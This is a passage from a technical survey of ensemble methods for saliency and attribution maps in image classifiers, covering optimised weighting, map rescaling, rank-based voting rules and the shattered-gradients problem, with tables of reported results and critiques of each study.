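| ResNet18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 | 2.956 | 2.729 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 | 0.483 | 0.467 |
| DeiT | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 | 0.407 | 0.339 |
| Swin | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 | 0.366 | 0.341 |

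Plain averaging performed worse on all five networks, although only slightly on ResNet18 and MobileNetV2. The weights chosen for faithfulness lowered Infidelity by 7 to 13 per cent compared with the best single method.

They also had the highest Faithfulness Correlation on every network. The gain over the best single method was larger on the transformers (from 0.31 to 0.37 on DeiT and from 0.23 to 0.28 on Swin) than on the convolutional networks, where it was at most 0.02. On DeiT, the members differed widely in quality, with an Infidelity of 0.385 for Grad-CAM but 0.568 for EigenCAM. Equal weights do badly in such cases because they count a poor map as much as a good one.

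### What each objective costs the other

Maps weighted for faithfulness were less robust than maps weighted for robustness, with Average-Sensitivity about 50 per cent higher on four networks and 15 per cent higher on ResNet18. They were also less robust than the plain average on every network except ResNet18. Maps weighted for robustness had Infidelity 9 to 22 per cent higher than maps weighted for faithfulness, and in most cases their Infidelity was also higher than that of the best single method.

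The combined objective avoided most of both losses. It fell short of the best attainable sensitivity by 2 to 8 per cent and of the best attainable Infidelity by 1 to 5 per cent. These figures come from different sets of members, but both show the same pattern.

The two-method example shows why a compromise between robustness and faithfulness can sacrifice so little of either. The sensitivity terms are still 1.0 and 0.5, with a cross-term of 0.2. If the Infidelity terms are 0.4 and 1.0, with a cross-term of 0.3, the first method is more faithful but less robust. Adding the two matrices gives a single quadratic programme for both measures.

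| Objective | Weight on first method | Sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Faithfulness | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

Each loss rises slowly near its own minimum and steeply further away, so a weight between the two minima does fairly well on both.

The trade-off between sensitivity and Infidelity is a matter of choice. Decker and colleagues divide each measure's matrix by its overall size and then add the results, which puts the measures on a common scale but doesn't determine which matters more. A radiologist checking for a watermark would presumably want more weight on faithfulness.

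The team recommends the combined weights as a default, but they don't always beat a well-chosen single method. On all three convolutional networks in the faithfulness test, the combined weights had a slightly lower Faithfulness Correlation than the best single method, for example 0.304 against 0.319 on MobileNetV2. On two of four further datasets, small images of blood cells and of skin lesions, their Infidelity was also slightly higher, which is worse.

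### Scores the weights did not optimise

An aggregate that minimises Infidelity should score well on it. Evaluating the aggregate on new random alterations checks for overfitting to the first 50, but not for a flaw in the measure itself. Decker and colleagues therefore scored their ResNet18 maps on several measures not used to choose the weights.

Some of these measures closely resemble the original ones. For these, the team replaced image parts with black or the image's mean colour, but still used blur to choose the weights. With black, the weights chosen for faithfulness gave an Infidelity of 2.82, against 3.14 for the best single method. With the mean colour, the figures were 2.78 and 3.10. This partly addresses the concern that results depend on what replaces the image parts. The team didn't repeat the check on DeiT or Swin, where the correlation gains were largest. The choice of replacement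 might matter more for those models, since Picard and colleagues found that it affected a test that adds pixels back more with a vision transformer than with a ResNet50.

The robustness weights again came first on three robustness measures that relate the change in a map to changes in the input, the network's internal features or its output. The combined weights roughly tied with Guided Backpropagation.

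ROAD (Remove and Debias) is a more independent test. It removes the highest-ranked pixels, fills each gap with a noisy average of the surrounding pixels, and records how far the network's confidence falls. A larger fall is better. These are the means over nine levels of removal, from 10 to 90 per cent of the pixels:

| Map | Mean fall |
|---|---|
| Weights for robustness | 10.37 |
| Weights for both | 10.25 |
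| VarGrad | 9.84 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 9.77 |
| Equal weights | 9.57 |
| Weights for faithfulness | 9.50 |

Of the four aggregates, the one with weights chosen for faithfulness ranked last, and it also did worse than two single methods. It did better than the equally weighted aggregate when ROAD removed up to 40 per cent of the pixels, but worse than Guided Backpropagation. The maps chosen for robustness, without using the class score, did best.

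This result supports the robustness and combined weights, which also lead on ROAD, a different kind of measure. It is evidence against choosing weights by Infidelity alone. One possible reason is that Infidelity measures how well attributions summed over large areas match changes in the score, while ROAD depends on the order of the pixels, so optimising for Infidelity can worsen that order. Another is that robustness weights suppress pixel-level noise, which would improve the order. The comparison covers one network and has no standard errors, so repeating it on a transformer would be valuable.

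### Robust maps that say little

The good ROAD scores also suggest that the robustness objective didn't favour uninformative maps among the seven gradient-based methods on ResNet18, but this result depends on the members. If they included the constant map that Yeh and colleagues warned about, the quadratic programme for robustness would give it all the weight, because its self-term and cross-terms are zero. RISE and Attention Rollout might also attract weight, since their maps are robust partly because they are nearly flat or hardly track the object. Anyone using the robustness objective should therefore screen the members first.

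Attribution maps with similar stability scores can differ greatly in faithfulness. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports mean stability between 0.83 and 0.89 for a small vision transformer and two families of convolutional networks. But when pixels were removed in order of importance, the area under the transformer's score curve was less than half that of either convolutional family, which indicates that its maps were much more faithful. The transformer also used a different attribution method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

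Noise in the input can also change the network's output. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that existing measures largely ignore such changes, so a poor score may reflect a weakness of the network rather than of the attribution method. The sensitivity objective has this problem because it adds noise of up to 0.1 to each input value without requiring the output to stay the same.

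### Weights that change with the image

The weights varied greatly from image to image, covering almost the whole range from 0 to 1 for most methods. The favoured methods also differed between networks. Decker and colleagues take this as evidence that no single method explains every prediction.

Some of the variation in the weights seems to depend on the content of the image. One experiment combined six versions of LIME that differed in how they divided the image and how strongly they limited the number of important regions. The sparser versions received significantly more weight when the object filled less than 20 per cent of the picture than when it filled over 60 per cent. This held for both VGG16 and a vision transformer, with 200 images of each kind.

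But weights can also vary because the loss hardly depends on them. In the two-method example, any weight on the first method between 0.14 and 0.41 keeps the loss within 5 per cent of the minimum. A different random set of noisy images could therefore noticeably change the weights and the map.

This matters for the robustness results. The sensitivity formula uses the same weights for the original image and its noisy copy. A user who submitted the noisy copy would get newly optimised weights, say $\omega'$, and the total change in the map would be

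$$\sum_i\omega_i\big(\phi^i(x+\varepsilon)-\phi^i(x)\big)+\sum_i(\omega_i'-\omega_i)\,\phi^i(x+\varepsilon).$$

If the evaluation held the weights fixed, as it almost certainly did, the reported sensitivity covers only the first term. Choosing new weights for each of the 200 test perturbations would have taken about 75 minutes per image on VGG16, or 26 days for all 500 images. The second term is large when the members disagree, which is also when aggregation looks most attractive. The whole procedure may therefore be less robust than reported, and the comparison leaves out an advantage of the plain average, whose weights are constant.

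Using one set of weights for a whole network would remove the second term, but the weights would no longer adapt to small and large objects. In 2020, Bhatt and colleagues formulated such a shared weight for two methods by averaging the sensitivity over a dataset.

### Computing time

To choose weights for faithfulness, the software computes each member's map once and then needs only the network's outputs for 50 altered images. With seven methods, this took 0.75 to 1.5 seconds per image. Choosing weights for robustness requires every member's map for every noisy image, which adds 350 maps. That took 8 seconds on ResNet18, 23 on VGG16 and 37 on DenseNet121. The combined objective took about a second longer.

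Decker and colleagues consider the extra computing time minor for critical decisions, and half a minute is acceptable for one X-ray. It becomes a burden with thousands of images or slow attribution methods. Nishankar and colleagues measured 11 seconds per image for occlusion, and at that speed, including it would add about nine minutes per image. This discourages including methods that don't depend on gradients, although Decker and colleagues recommend a diverse set.

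### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

In *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) weight explanation methods by faithfulness, stability and complexity. For each prediction of a random forest on tabular data, they score LIME, SHAP and the rule-based method Anchor on all three criteria, then use a decision-making formula to turn the scores into weights. TOPSIS, the best of the eight formulas they tried, favours methods that are close to the best observed value on each criterion and far from the worst. They then add up the weighted feature ranks, counting first place as 1, second as 1/4 and third as 1/9.

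Their main aim is only that the aggregate should not come last on any criterion. Using ranks avoids comparing scores on different scales. But the formula evaluates each method separately, so it has no cross-terms. In the two-method example, it would assign the same weights whether the cross-term was 0.2, where mixing helps, or 0.5, where it doesn't.

*MESD* (2026), which measures whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people, also mixes methods with non-negative weights that add up to one. The user can set the weights or optimise them for reliability. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) applies weighting within a single method. Integrated Gradients with several baselines usually averages the results equally. The new version weights each baseline by its estimated suitability for the image, which improved results in a pixel-removal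 test on both convolutional networks and transformers.

Other methods produce new maps instead of combining existing ones. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a separate network to produce maps that do well when pixels are removed or added back in order of importance. Sorting pixels is not a smooth operation, so training uses a smooth approximation. The trained network needs only one pass per image, and its maps scored better than those of existing methods on ImageNet transformers. *DeepFaith* (2025) aims to do well on many faithfulness measures at once. On DeiT, it had the best average rank over ten of them, 2.9, and beat Guided Backpropagation on the region-removal score by 0.75 to 0.63. It did not lead on every measure, however, and scored 0.57 against 0.85 for Guided Backpropagation on the test that adds pixels back.

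*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) found that optimising maps for a faithfulness score without constraints produced maps that scored well when pixels were added back, but that also made the network predict the target class from an entirely black image. This happened in 97 per cent of cases on ResNet50 and 99.5 per cent on a small DeiT. The optimiser had apparently found patterns that trigger the class instead of the evidence in the picture. With suitable constraints, the rate fell to 0.1 per cent. A mixture of seven existing maps has only six free weights, which leaves much less room for this failure, though the ROAD result shows that a smaller mismatch between measures can remain.

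Three of the original team, Decker, Tresp and Buettner, have since worked on the individual methods being combined. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) studies methods such as LIME that query the network on images with missing regions. On such images, the network's probabilities often don't match how often it is right. The paper's remedy, ReCalX, divides the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, which keeps the order of the classes. It groups images by how much is missing and uses a separate constant for each group. On ImageNet, ReCalX lowered Average-Sensitivity by 3 to 23 per cent for LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on all four networks tested.

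Poor calibration affects all methods that query the network in this way, so reweighting them can't remove it. Recalibrating before choosing the weights would address both problems, but the 2025 experiments test each method separately.

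## Rescaling maps and voting on image patches

The average of several attribution maps depends on the scale of each map. RISE scores are differences in probability between 0 and 1, SmoothGrad scores are usually tiny gradients, and PolyCAM, which combines feature maps from every convolutional layer, can produce arbitrarily large values. In *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (Mahlau and Nolde, 2022), PolyCAM dominated the average when such maps were not rescaled first.

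Two methods might produce the three-pixel maps $(0.03,\,0.01,\,0)$ and $(0,\,20,\,40)$. The first method ranks pixel 1 highest and the second ranks pixel 3 highest. The first map has almost no effect on the plain average. Rescaling both maps before averaging increases its influence, but which pixel then ranks highest depends on the kind of rescaling.

| Rescaling | First map | Second map | Average | Highest pixel |
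|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.03, 0.01, 0) | (0, 20, 40) | (0.015, 10.005, 20) | 3 |
| Divide by the total | (0.75, 0.25, 0) | (0, 0.33, 0.67) | (0.38, 0.29, 0.33) | 1 |
| Stretch to run from 0 to 1 | (1, 0.33, 0) | (0, 0.5, 1) | (0.50, 0.42, 0.50) | 1 and 3 tie |
| Standardise | (1.34, −0.27, −1.07) | (−1.22, 0, 1.22) | (0.06, −0.13, 0.08) | 3 |

Standardising a map means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This can also change the signs of scores. For example, pixel 2 counts in favour of the class in the first map but has a negative score after standardising. AGG-Mean divides by the total, which gives sharp peaks more influence. Stretching gives broad maps, such as those of Grad-CAM and RISE, more influence because many of their pixels have values near the maximum.

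### Rescaling and combination rules on ResNet-18

Mahlau and Nolde combined seven attribution maps of each image: SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients, Grad-CAM, PolyCAM, RISE and iGOS++, which searches for a small mask that preserves the prediction. They used ResNet-18 and 2,000 images each from ImageNet and a dataset of German traffic signs. To compute the deletion score, they replaced pixels with noise, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured the area under the curve of the class score as it fell, so lower is better. For the insertion score, they added pixels in the same order to an image of pure noise, so higher is better.

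Stretching a map gave the best insertion score, and dividing it by its total or its norm gave the best deletion score. Standardising came close to the best score on both, so Mahlau and Nolde recommend it. They then compared ten ways of combining the standardised maps, six of which appear here.

| Combination rule | ImageNet, insertion | ImageNet, deletion | Traffic signs, insertion | Traffic signs, deletion |
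|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.3808 | 0.0296 | 0.6740 | 0.0667 |
| Average minus half the standard deviation | 0.3896 | 0.0298 | 0.6798 | 0.0657 |
| Average divided by disagreement | 0.3819 | 0.0296 | 0.6739 | 0.0671 |
| Lower quartile | 0.3713 | 0.0295 | 0.6720 | 0.0675 |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | 0.3827 | 0.0301 | 0.6312 | 0.0744 |
| Contextual improvement | 0.2646 | 0.0324 | 0.5908 | 0.0827 |

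The second rule lowers a pixel's score where the methods disagree. Mahlau and Nolde tuned all the rules on ImageNet, so the traffic signs are the fairer test, and there the second rule improved on the plain average by 0.9 per cent on insertion and 1.5 per cent on deletion. Dividing by disagreement, as AGG-Var does, suits standardised maps less well, because greater disagreement moves a negative average towards zero and so raises the pixel's rank.

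Contextual improvement comes from Bayesian optimisation, a technique for deciding where to sample next. This rule and four related ones did worse than the plain average on all four scores, mostly because they produce nearly binary maps that leave many pixels tied. The restricted Boltzmann machine is a small neural network that learns a common pattern from the maps. *A Robust Unsupervised Ensemble of Feature-Based Explanations using Restricted Boltzmann Machines* reported that this network outperformed basic ensembles, but Mahlau and Nolde could not reproduce the network's low deletion scores, and its settings transferred badly to traffic signs.

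On ImageNet, the plain average beat every individual method on insertion but lost to three of them on deletion. Mahlau and Nolde also built the ensemble one method at a time, from best to worst. The insertion score fell when they added the fourth, fifth and seventh methods, and the deletion score was best with only two. They still recommend using all available methods, since the losses were small and finding the best subset is tedious.

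*NormEnsembleXAI* (Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek, 2024) tested three rescalings with four combination rules on twelve attribution methods, again using ResNet-18, with 500 ImageNet images. The maps were either standardised, scaled without subtracting the mean, or rescaled by subtracting the median and dividing by the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the values). In the table, "random class" measures how similar a map for the predicted class is to one for another class chosen at random, so a low value means that the map is specific to its class.

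| Map | Pixel removal (lower is better) | Random class (lower is better) | Instability under noise (lower is better) | Sparseness (higher is better) | Pointing Game (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the single methods | 0.051 | 0.367 | 0.549 | 0.553 | 0.72 |
| Average, standardised | 0.023 | 0.107 | 0.325 | 0.462 | 0.79 |
| Average, scaled only | 0.023 | 0.167 | 0.314 | 0.469 | 0.79 |
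| Average, median and interquartile range | 0.061 | 0.344 | 1.064 | 0.728 | 0.70 |
| Maximum, standardised | 0.022 | 0.590 | 0.207 | 0.359 | 0.67 |
| Autoweighted | 0.024 | 0.344 | 0.249 | 0.526 | 0.76 |
| Trained on object outlines | 0.102 | 0.735 | 0.227 | 0.395 | 0.81 |

Rescaling with the interquartile range made the average less than a third as robust as ordinary standardisation did. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues attribute this to the median and interquartile range not being smooth functions, but their formula computes both over all the images, so changing one image would barely affect them. A more likely cause is that this scaling gives more weight to spiky maps. If most of a map's values are close to zero, its interquartile range is tiny, and dividing by it makes the peaks very large. The average was also highly sparse, which fits this explanation.

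Taking the maximum instead of the average left the pixel-removal score almost unchanged but made the maps much less specific to their class. The maximum keeps the peaks of every member's map, including those of Guided Backpropagation, whose maps look almost the same for different classes.

On every measure, at least one single method beat the ensembles, though a different one each time. But the ensembles did reasonably well on everything except sparseness. Averaging can also lose information, since two scores of equal size and opposite sign cancel. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) avoids this by ranking features by absolute value, averaging the ranks, and penalising features on which the methods disagree about the sign.

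The last two rows of the table show more elaborate alternatives. Autoweighted, which Bobek, Bałaga and Nalepa (2021) proposed in *Towards Model-Agnostic Ensemble Explanations*, weights each attribution method by its stability under noise and across separately trained networks. Once the maps were computed, it took 49 seconds per image, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the averages, and it scored no better on pixel removal. The other alternative fits a regression model that predicts an object's outline from the attribution maps. It had the highest Pointing Game score but was half as faithful as the typical single method on pixel removal. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues noticed that it put its highest scores in the centre of the picture, where objects usually are.

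### From scores to ranks

If the scale of the scores is arbitrary, one can discard it and keep only their order. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*. They studied networks that detect two defects in barley grains, a fungal infection and missing husk. Before averaging the maps of 13 methods, they replaced the values in each map with values from a standard normal distribution, keeping the order of the pixels. A pixel's new value depends only on its rank, so the average is a kind of vote among the methods.

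The averaged map came ninth of 14 for the fungus and seventh for the husk in a ranking that combined robustness, faithfulness and agreement with human annotations, although Tětková and colleagues report that it beat a randomly chosen method on many individual measures. They suspect that missing results lowered its position. Their formula may also have lowered it, because averaging $1/\text{rank}$ over the measures rewards occasional first places and puts an ensemble that does fairly well on everything at a disadvantage. For example, a method that comes third every time scores 0.33, while one that alternates between first and last of 14 scores 0.54.

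### AGREE

*AGREE* also starts from ranks. In the original version, Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023) ranked the features for each method and gave more weight to methods that agreed with the others. To measure agreement, they checked whether inputs with similar explanations under one method also had similar explanations under another. They tested AGREE on eight tabular and text datasets by using the combined ranks as feature weights in a nearest-neighbour predictor, assuming that good weights improve its predictions.

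For explanations of individual predictions, the agreement weights beat the plain average of ranks on six datasets, tied on one and lost on one. Against a predictor with no feature weights, they won on only two, tied on three and lost on three. The test is indirect, because the nearest-neighbour predictor isn't the network that the methods explain. In the printed formula, the agreement weights cancel out and leave the plain average. The published results differ from that average, so the software presumably computes something different.

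Agreement is a doubtful basis for weights, since several methods can share an error. *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI* (Pirie, 2025) weights methods by robustness instead. To measure robustness, it moves from the input towards another member of the same class near the decision boundary, and compares how fast the explanation changes with how fast the input does. Pirie reasons that real neighbours give more realistic test inputs than random noise. On the Infidelity metric, the robustness-weighted average and the plain mean did best, and they performed alike when the methods had similar robustness scores.

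Pirie presents image regions as an extension of AGREE, but the image experiment did not use AGREE's weights. The experiment compared Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients with maps of where people looked when judging whether a newborn was in pain. Agreement was higher over whole facial regions, such as the nose and mouth, than over single pixels. Whether robustness weights help on images remains untested.

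### What patches change

Larger units can legitimately remove some disagreement between methods by grouping pixels that interact. In the four-pixel example, occlusion gives $(3,0,0,0)$ and Integrated Gradients gives $(3,1,1,0)$, because pixels 2 and 3 can substitute for each other. If those two pixels form one patch, covering it lowers the score by 2, and its Integrated Gradients values also add up to 2, so both methods give $(3,2,0)$. In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues trace much disagreement to such interactions between features. Their "regions" are groups of similar inputs, not parts of an image, but *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* extends the analysis to patches of pixels.

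The benefit depends on where the patch borders are. With patches of pixels 1–2 and 3–4, occlusion gives $(3,0)$ and Integrated Gradients gives $(4,1)$. The benefit also depends on recomputing the attribution for whole patches. Averaging the single-pixel occlusion scores still gives the patch of pixels 2 and 3 a score of zero. A regular grid with averaged scores takes the least computation but has neither advantage, though it does make the maps coarser and easier to rank consistently.

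### Four ways to count the votes

In April 2026, Xu, Anguita and colleagues, in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, treated attribution methods as voters and patches as candidates. Each method ranks the patches by their average attribution, and a voting rule merges the rankings. They compared four rules, which can give different answers even in a tiny election. Suppose three methods rank four patches as follows:

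- first method: A, B, C, D
- second method: B, A, C, D
- third method: D, A, B, C

**Borda count** gives a patch 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second, 1 for each third and none for last place. A gets 7 points, B 6, D 3 and C 2, so the ranking is A, B, D, C. Sorting the patches by their average rank gives the same order.

**Kemeny-Young** chooses the order with the fewest disagreements, counting one each time a voter ranks a pair of patches the other way round. The order A, B, C, D disagrees with the three methods on 0, 1 and 3 pairs, a total of 4. Borda's order disagrees on 1, 2 and 2 pairs, a total of 5. No order has a total below 4, so Kemeny-Young returns A, B, C, D.

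Kemeny-Young and Borda disagree about the last two places. Kemeny-Young puts C above D because two of the three methods do. Borda puts D above C because it also counts how far apart the two patches are in each ranking, and the third method ranks D well above C. Borda's order is better if the third method has detected a patch that the others missed, but Kemeny-Young's is better if the third method is wrong.

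**Reciprocal rank fusion** gives a patch $1/(c+r)$ points for rank $r$, where $c$ is a constant, commonly 60. D gets $1/64+1/64+1/61=0.0476$ and C gets 0.0474, so the order is again A, B, D, C. With hundreds of patches, this rule weights the top of each ranking much more heavily than Borda does. Chatterjee and colleagues used a version for tabular data that gives $1/r^2$ points, which favors the top ranks even more.

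**The Schulze method** also starts from majorities between pairs. In this example they all fit the order A, B, C, D, so Schulze returns that order. The method also compares chains of majorities, but this matters only when the majorities form a cycle. Suppose that seven of ten methods prefer A to B, seven prefer B to C, and six prefer C to A. Schulze sets the strength of a chain to that of its smallest majority, so the chain from A through B to C has a strength of 7. This beats the direct majority of 6 for C over A, so Schulze overrides that majority and returns A, B, C.

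*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) proposes a way to choose among such rules without knowing the true ranking. It repeatedly splits the voters at random into two halves and prefers the rule whose two results agree most. But a rule that always returned the same order would score best on this test, just as a constant map scores best on robustness.

### The noise model

Xu and colleagues argue that voting works when the rankings are noisy copies of one true ranking $\pi^*$. They assume that a method produces the ranking $\pi$ with probability

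$$P(\pi\mid\pi^*)\propto e^{-\gamma\, d(\pi,\pi^*)},$$

where $d$ is a distance between rankings and $\gamma$ controls the noise. Rankings far from the true one are exponentially less likely. If $d$ counts pairs in the opposite order and $\gamma=\ln 2$, every additional reversed pair halves the probability.

This assumption can justify a voting rule. If the methods err independently, the probability of seeing all their rankings is the product of the individual probabilities, which is proportional to

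$$e^{-\gamma\sum_j d(\pi_j,\pi^*)} .$$

The most likely true ranking is therefore the one with the smallest total distance from the votes. When $d$ counts reversed pairs, this is the Kemeny-Young ranking. When $d$ is the sum of squared differences in rank, it is the Borda ranking, as the description of rank aggregation in *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) implies. The two rules therefore assume different versions of the model. Xu and colleagues give the sum of absolute differences as their example of $d$, which matches neither version, and they do not derive reciprocal rank fusion or Schulze.

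Nobody knows the true ranking of the patches, so the model can't be checked directly. Xu and colleagues use a substitute:

1. Take the top $n$ attribution methods.
2. Combine their rankings with the chosen voting rule and treat the result as $\pi^*$.
3. Measure the distance of every member's ranking from this result, over all images.
4. Compare the distances with the model using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks at the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

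They keep the smallest $n$ that passes. The paper doesn't state which score determines the "top" methods, or how many methods passed.

The check is partly circular, because it measures the members' distances from their own consensus. A passing result also means only that the test found no clear misfit. And if the test compares the distances themselves with an exponential distribution, as the paper's wording suggests, it could reject rankings that fit the model perfectly. An exponential curve is highest at zero, but the most likely distance under the model may not be zero. The true ranking is the single most likely ranking, but many more rankings are a short distance away. With four patches, one order has no reversed pairs, three orders have one and five have two. If each reversal halves the probability, the relative chances of these distances are 1, 1.5 and 1.25, so one reversal is more likely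 than none. With 256 patches, the typical number of reversals would be about 253, give or take 22.

### Results on ImageNet and DermaMNIST

Xu and colleagues tested ten attribution methods on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, using ImageNet and three medical datasets. The paper itself gives results for ResNet-18 on ImageNet and on DermaMNIST, which has seven classes of skin-lesion images. They divided each image into patches of 14×14 pixels and replaced the 20 highest-ranked patches with the dataset's average colour. A standard ImageNet input has 256 patches, so this masked about 8 per cent of the image.

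They define fidelity as the drop in performance after masking and consistency as the percentage of predictions that change. But they mark lower values as better for both, so the figures are presumably the remaining accuracy and the percentage of predictions that stay the same.

| Map | ImageNet, fidelity | ImageNet, consistency | DermaMNIST, fidelity | DermaMNIST, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
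| Best single method | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Simple average | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Borda, all methods | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Borda, filtered | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Kemeny-Young, all methods | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Kemeny-Young, filtered | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion, all methods | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion, filtered | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
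| Schulze, all methods | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Schulze, filtered | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

On ImageNet, no vote among all ten methods matched the best single method's fidelity, but every filtered vote exceeded it, by 0.02 to 0.04. On consistency, where lower is better, the filtered votes scored 0.37 to 0.43, all worse than the best single method's 0.34. Filtering also made Kemeny-Young's consistency slightly worse. Xu and colleagues conclude that votes that satisfy the model improve consistently on the best single explanation, but these results do not fully support that conclusion.

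Results are more favourable on DermaMNIST, where all the filtered votes beat the best single method on both measures. However, unfiltered Borda and Kemeny-Young also had slightly better fidelity than the best single method, so filtering isn't always necessary. Their lead was only 0.01, which could easily be chance with a test set of 2,005 images, and the table has no standard errors.

The paper also measures how much image noise worsens these scores. On ImageNet with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, the filtered votes lost 0.30 to 0.31 in fidelity, while the best single method lost 0.33. On DermaMNIST with the same noise, they lost 0.07 to 0.10 and the best single method lost 0.03, so the gain in fidelity didn't always come with a gain in robustness.

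Filtering also narrowed the differences between the four rules, whose fidelity on ImageNet ranged from 0.35 to 0.39 without it and from 0.30 to 0.32 with it. The rules differ so little partly because the masking test ignores the order within the top 20. In the four-patch election, for example, all four rules choose A and B if the top two patches count, and they differ only if the top three do. The choice of which members vote seems to matter more than the choice of rule.

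### Does it matter that the voters aren't independent?

The argument for voting also assumes that the rankings are independent, but rankings from ten explanations of one network are not. Xu and colleagues tested this assumption by splitting the data into separate parts, training a network on each part, and explaining the networks with different methods. The results did not differ meaningfully from those obtained when all the networks were trained on the same data, and they conclude that a lack of independence does little harm in practice.

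The experiment removes only the dependence that comes from shared training images. Networks trained on different halves of ImageNet will still learn many of the same features, and related attribution methods will still make related errors. Eight of the ten methods send a signal backwards through the network, while the other two, occlusion and feature ablation, cover parts of the image. A group that large can decide the vote if its members agree, since Kemeny-Young and Schulze would return a ranking shared by six of the ten methods regardless of the other four.

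A more direct test would keep the network fixed and change which attribution methods vote. For example, one could add several versions of Integrated Gradients with slightly different baselines and see whether the combined ranking gets worse.

### A better fit or fewer weak methods?

The filter is meant to select members that satisfy the noise model, but it also discards the lowest-ranked methods, and either could explain the gain. Mahlau and Nolde improved their ensemble by leaving out weak members, without any noise model, and optimised weights can have a similar effect by giving a poor method no weight. Xu and colleagues do not report the simplest comparison, a plain average of the same filtered methods. If that average also scored about 0.31 on ImageNet, neither the voting rules nor the noise model would be needed to explain the improvement.

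A good fit to the model doesn't show that the ranking recovered by voting is a correct explanation, because the model only describes how the votes scatter around their centre. For example, an edge detector ranks patches without using the network at all. If ten noisy copies of its ranking followed the model exactly, voting would recover that ranking very accurately.

To test whether the fit contributes anything, an experimenter could use all 1,013 subsets of the ten methods that have at least two members. The maps, which take the most computation, have already been computed. The experimenter would score the single methods and run the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on one set of images, then measure the fidelity of each vote on a second set. The comparison would pair subsets of equal size and equal average member quality, where one subset passes the test and the other fails. If the passing subsets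 score better, the noise model is useful, but if they score the same, the gain comes from dropping weak methods.

The pairs should also match in how much their members disagree, because ten similar rankings would lie close to their consensus and might pass the test for that reason alone. The comparison should use the same subsets for every voting rule. In the published experiment, the test uses each rule's own consensus, so the filtered Borda and Kemeny-Young results may come from different sets of methods.

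## How network depth and task complexity change the gain

In their removal test, Rieger and Hansen saw the largest gain from aggregation on ResNet101, the deepest of their five networks. The gain disappeared on small pictures of digits. They hypothesised that aggregation helps more with complex networks and tasks because attribution methods disagree more in those cases. There are theoretical reasons to expect noisier maps in deeper networks, but averaging doesn't necessarily help noisier maps more. Most of the extra gain on ResNet101 came from a fall in the best single method's score. Nobody seems to have tested aggregates on networks that differ only in depth.

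### Shattered gradients

Gradients at different inputs become less alike as a network gets deeper. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, showed this first on a toy network with random weights, one numerical input and 200 ReLU neurons per layer. They computed the slope of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs. The slope changed gradually from one input to the next, like a random walk, when the network had one hidden layer, but with 24 layers it resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before.

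Their proof counts paths through the network. A gradient is a sum over all the paths on which every neuron is active, and each path contributes the product of its weights. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half the neurons in each layer are active for any one input and a quarter are active for both inputs of a typical pair. After $L$ layers, a share $1/2^L$ of the paths is active for one input and $1/4^L$ is active for both. Different paths have uncorrelated weights, so only the shared paths make the two gradients similar. Their correlation is

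$$\frac{1/4^L}{1/2^L}=\frac{1}{2^L},$$

which is already down to about 0.001 with ten layers.

Residual networks lose this similarity more slowly because their shortcuts are open for every input, which adds shared paths. With shortcuts alone, the correlation falls as $(3/4)^L$, reaching 0.06 after ten layers. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values between layers, slows the decline to roughly $1/\sqrt L$. For 100 layers, the model then predicts a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if each block's output is multiplied by 0.1 before joining the shortcut. Without shortcuts, the correlation at that depth is practically zero. Balduzzi and colleagues found the same contrast in convolutional networks with up to 50 layers on CIFAR-10 images.

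These results describe networks before training, and the team expected training to reduce the shattering. The formula applies to typical pairs of inputs, such as two unrelated photographs. A photograph and a slightly noisy copy activate mostly the same neurons, so the formula doesn't predict how much slight noise changes an attribution map.

Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, suggested that shattered gradients make deep networks' attribution maps look noisy. They didn't vary depth systematically, but they averaged Integrated Gradients over different numbers of random baselines on two deep networks. Going from one baseline to five lowered their measure of pixel-to-pixel noise by 6 per cent on DenseNet121 and 7 per cent on ResNet152. Their perturbation score, which measures how fast the class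 score falls when noise replaces the top-ranked regions, hardly changed on either network. The deeper network gained about as much as the shallower one, but both are very deep and have shortcut connections.

### Depth and width after training

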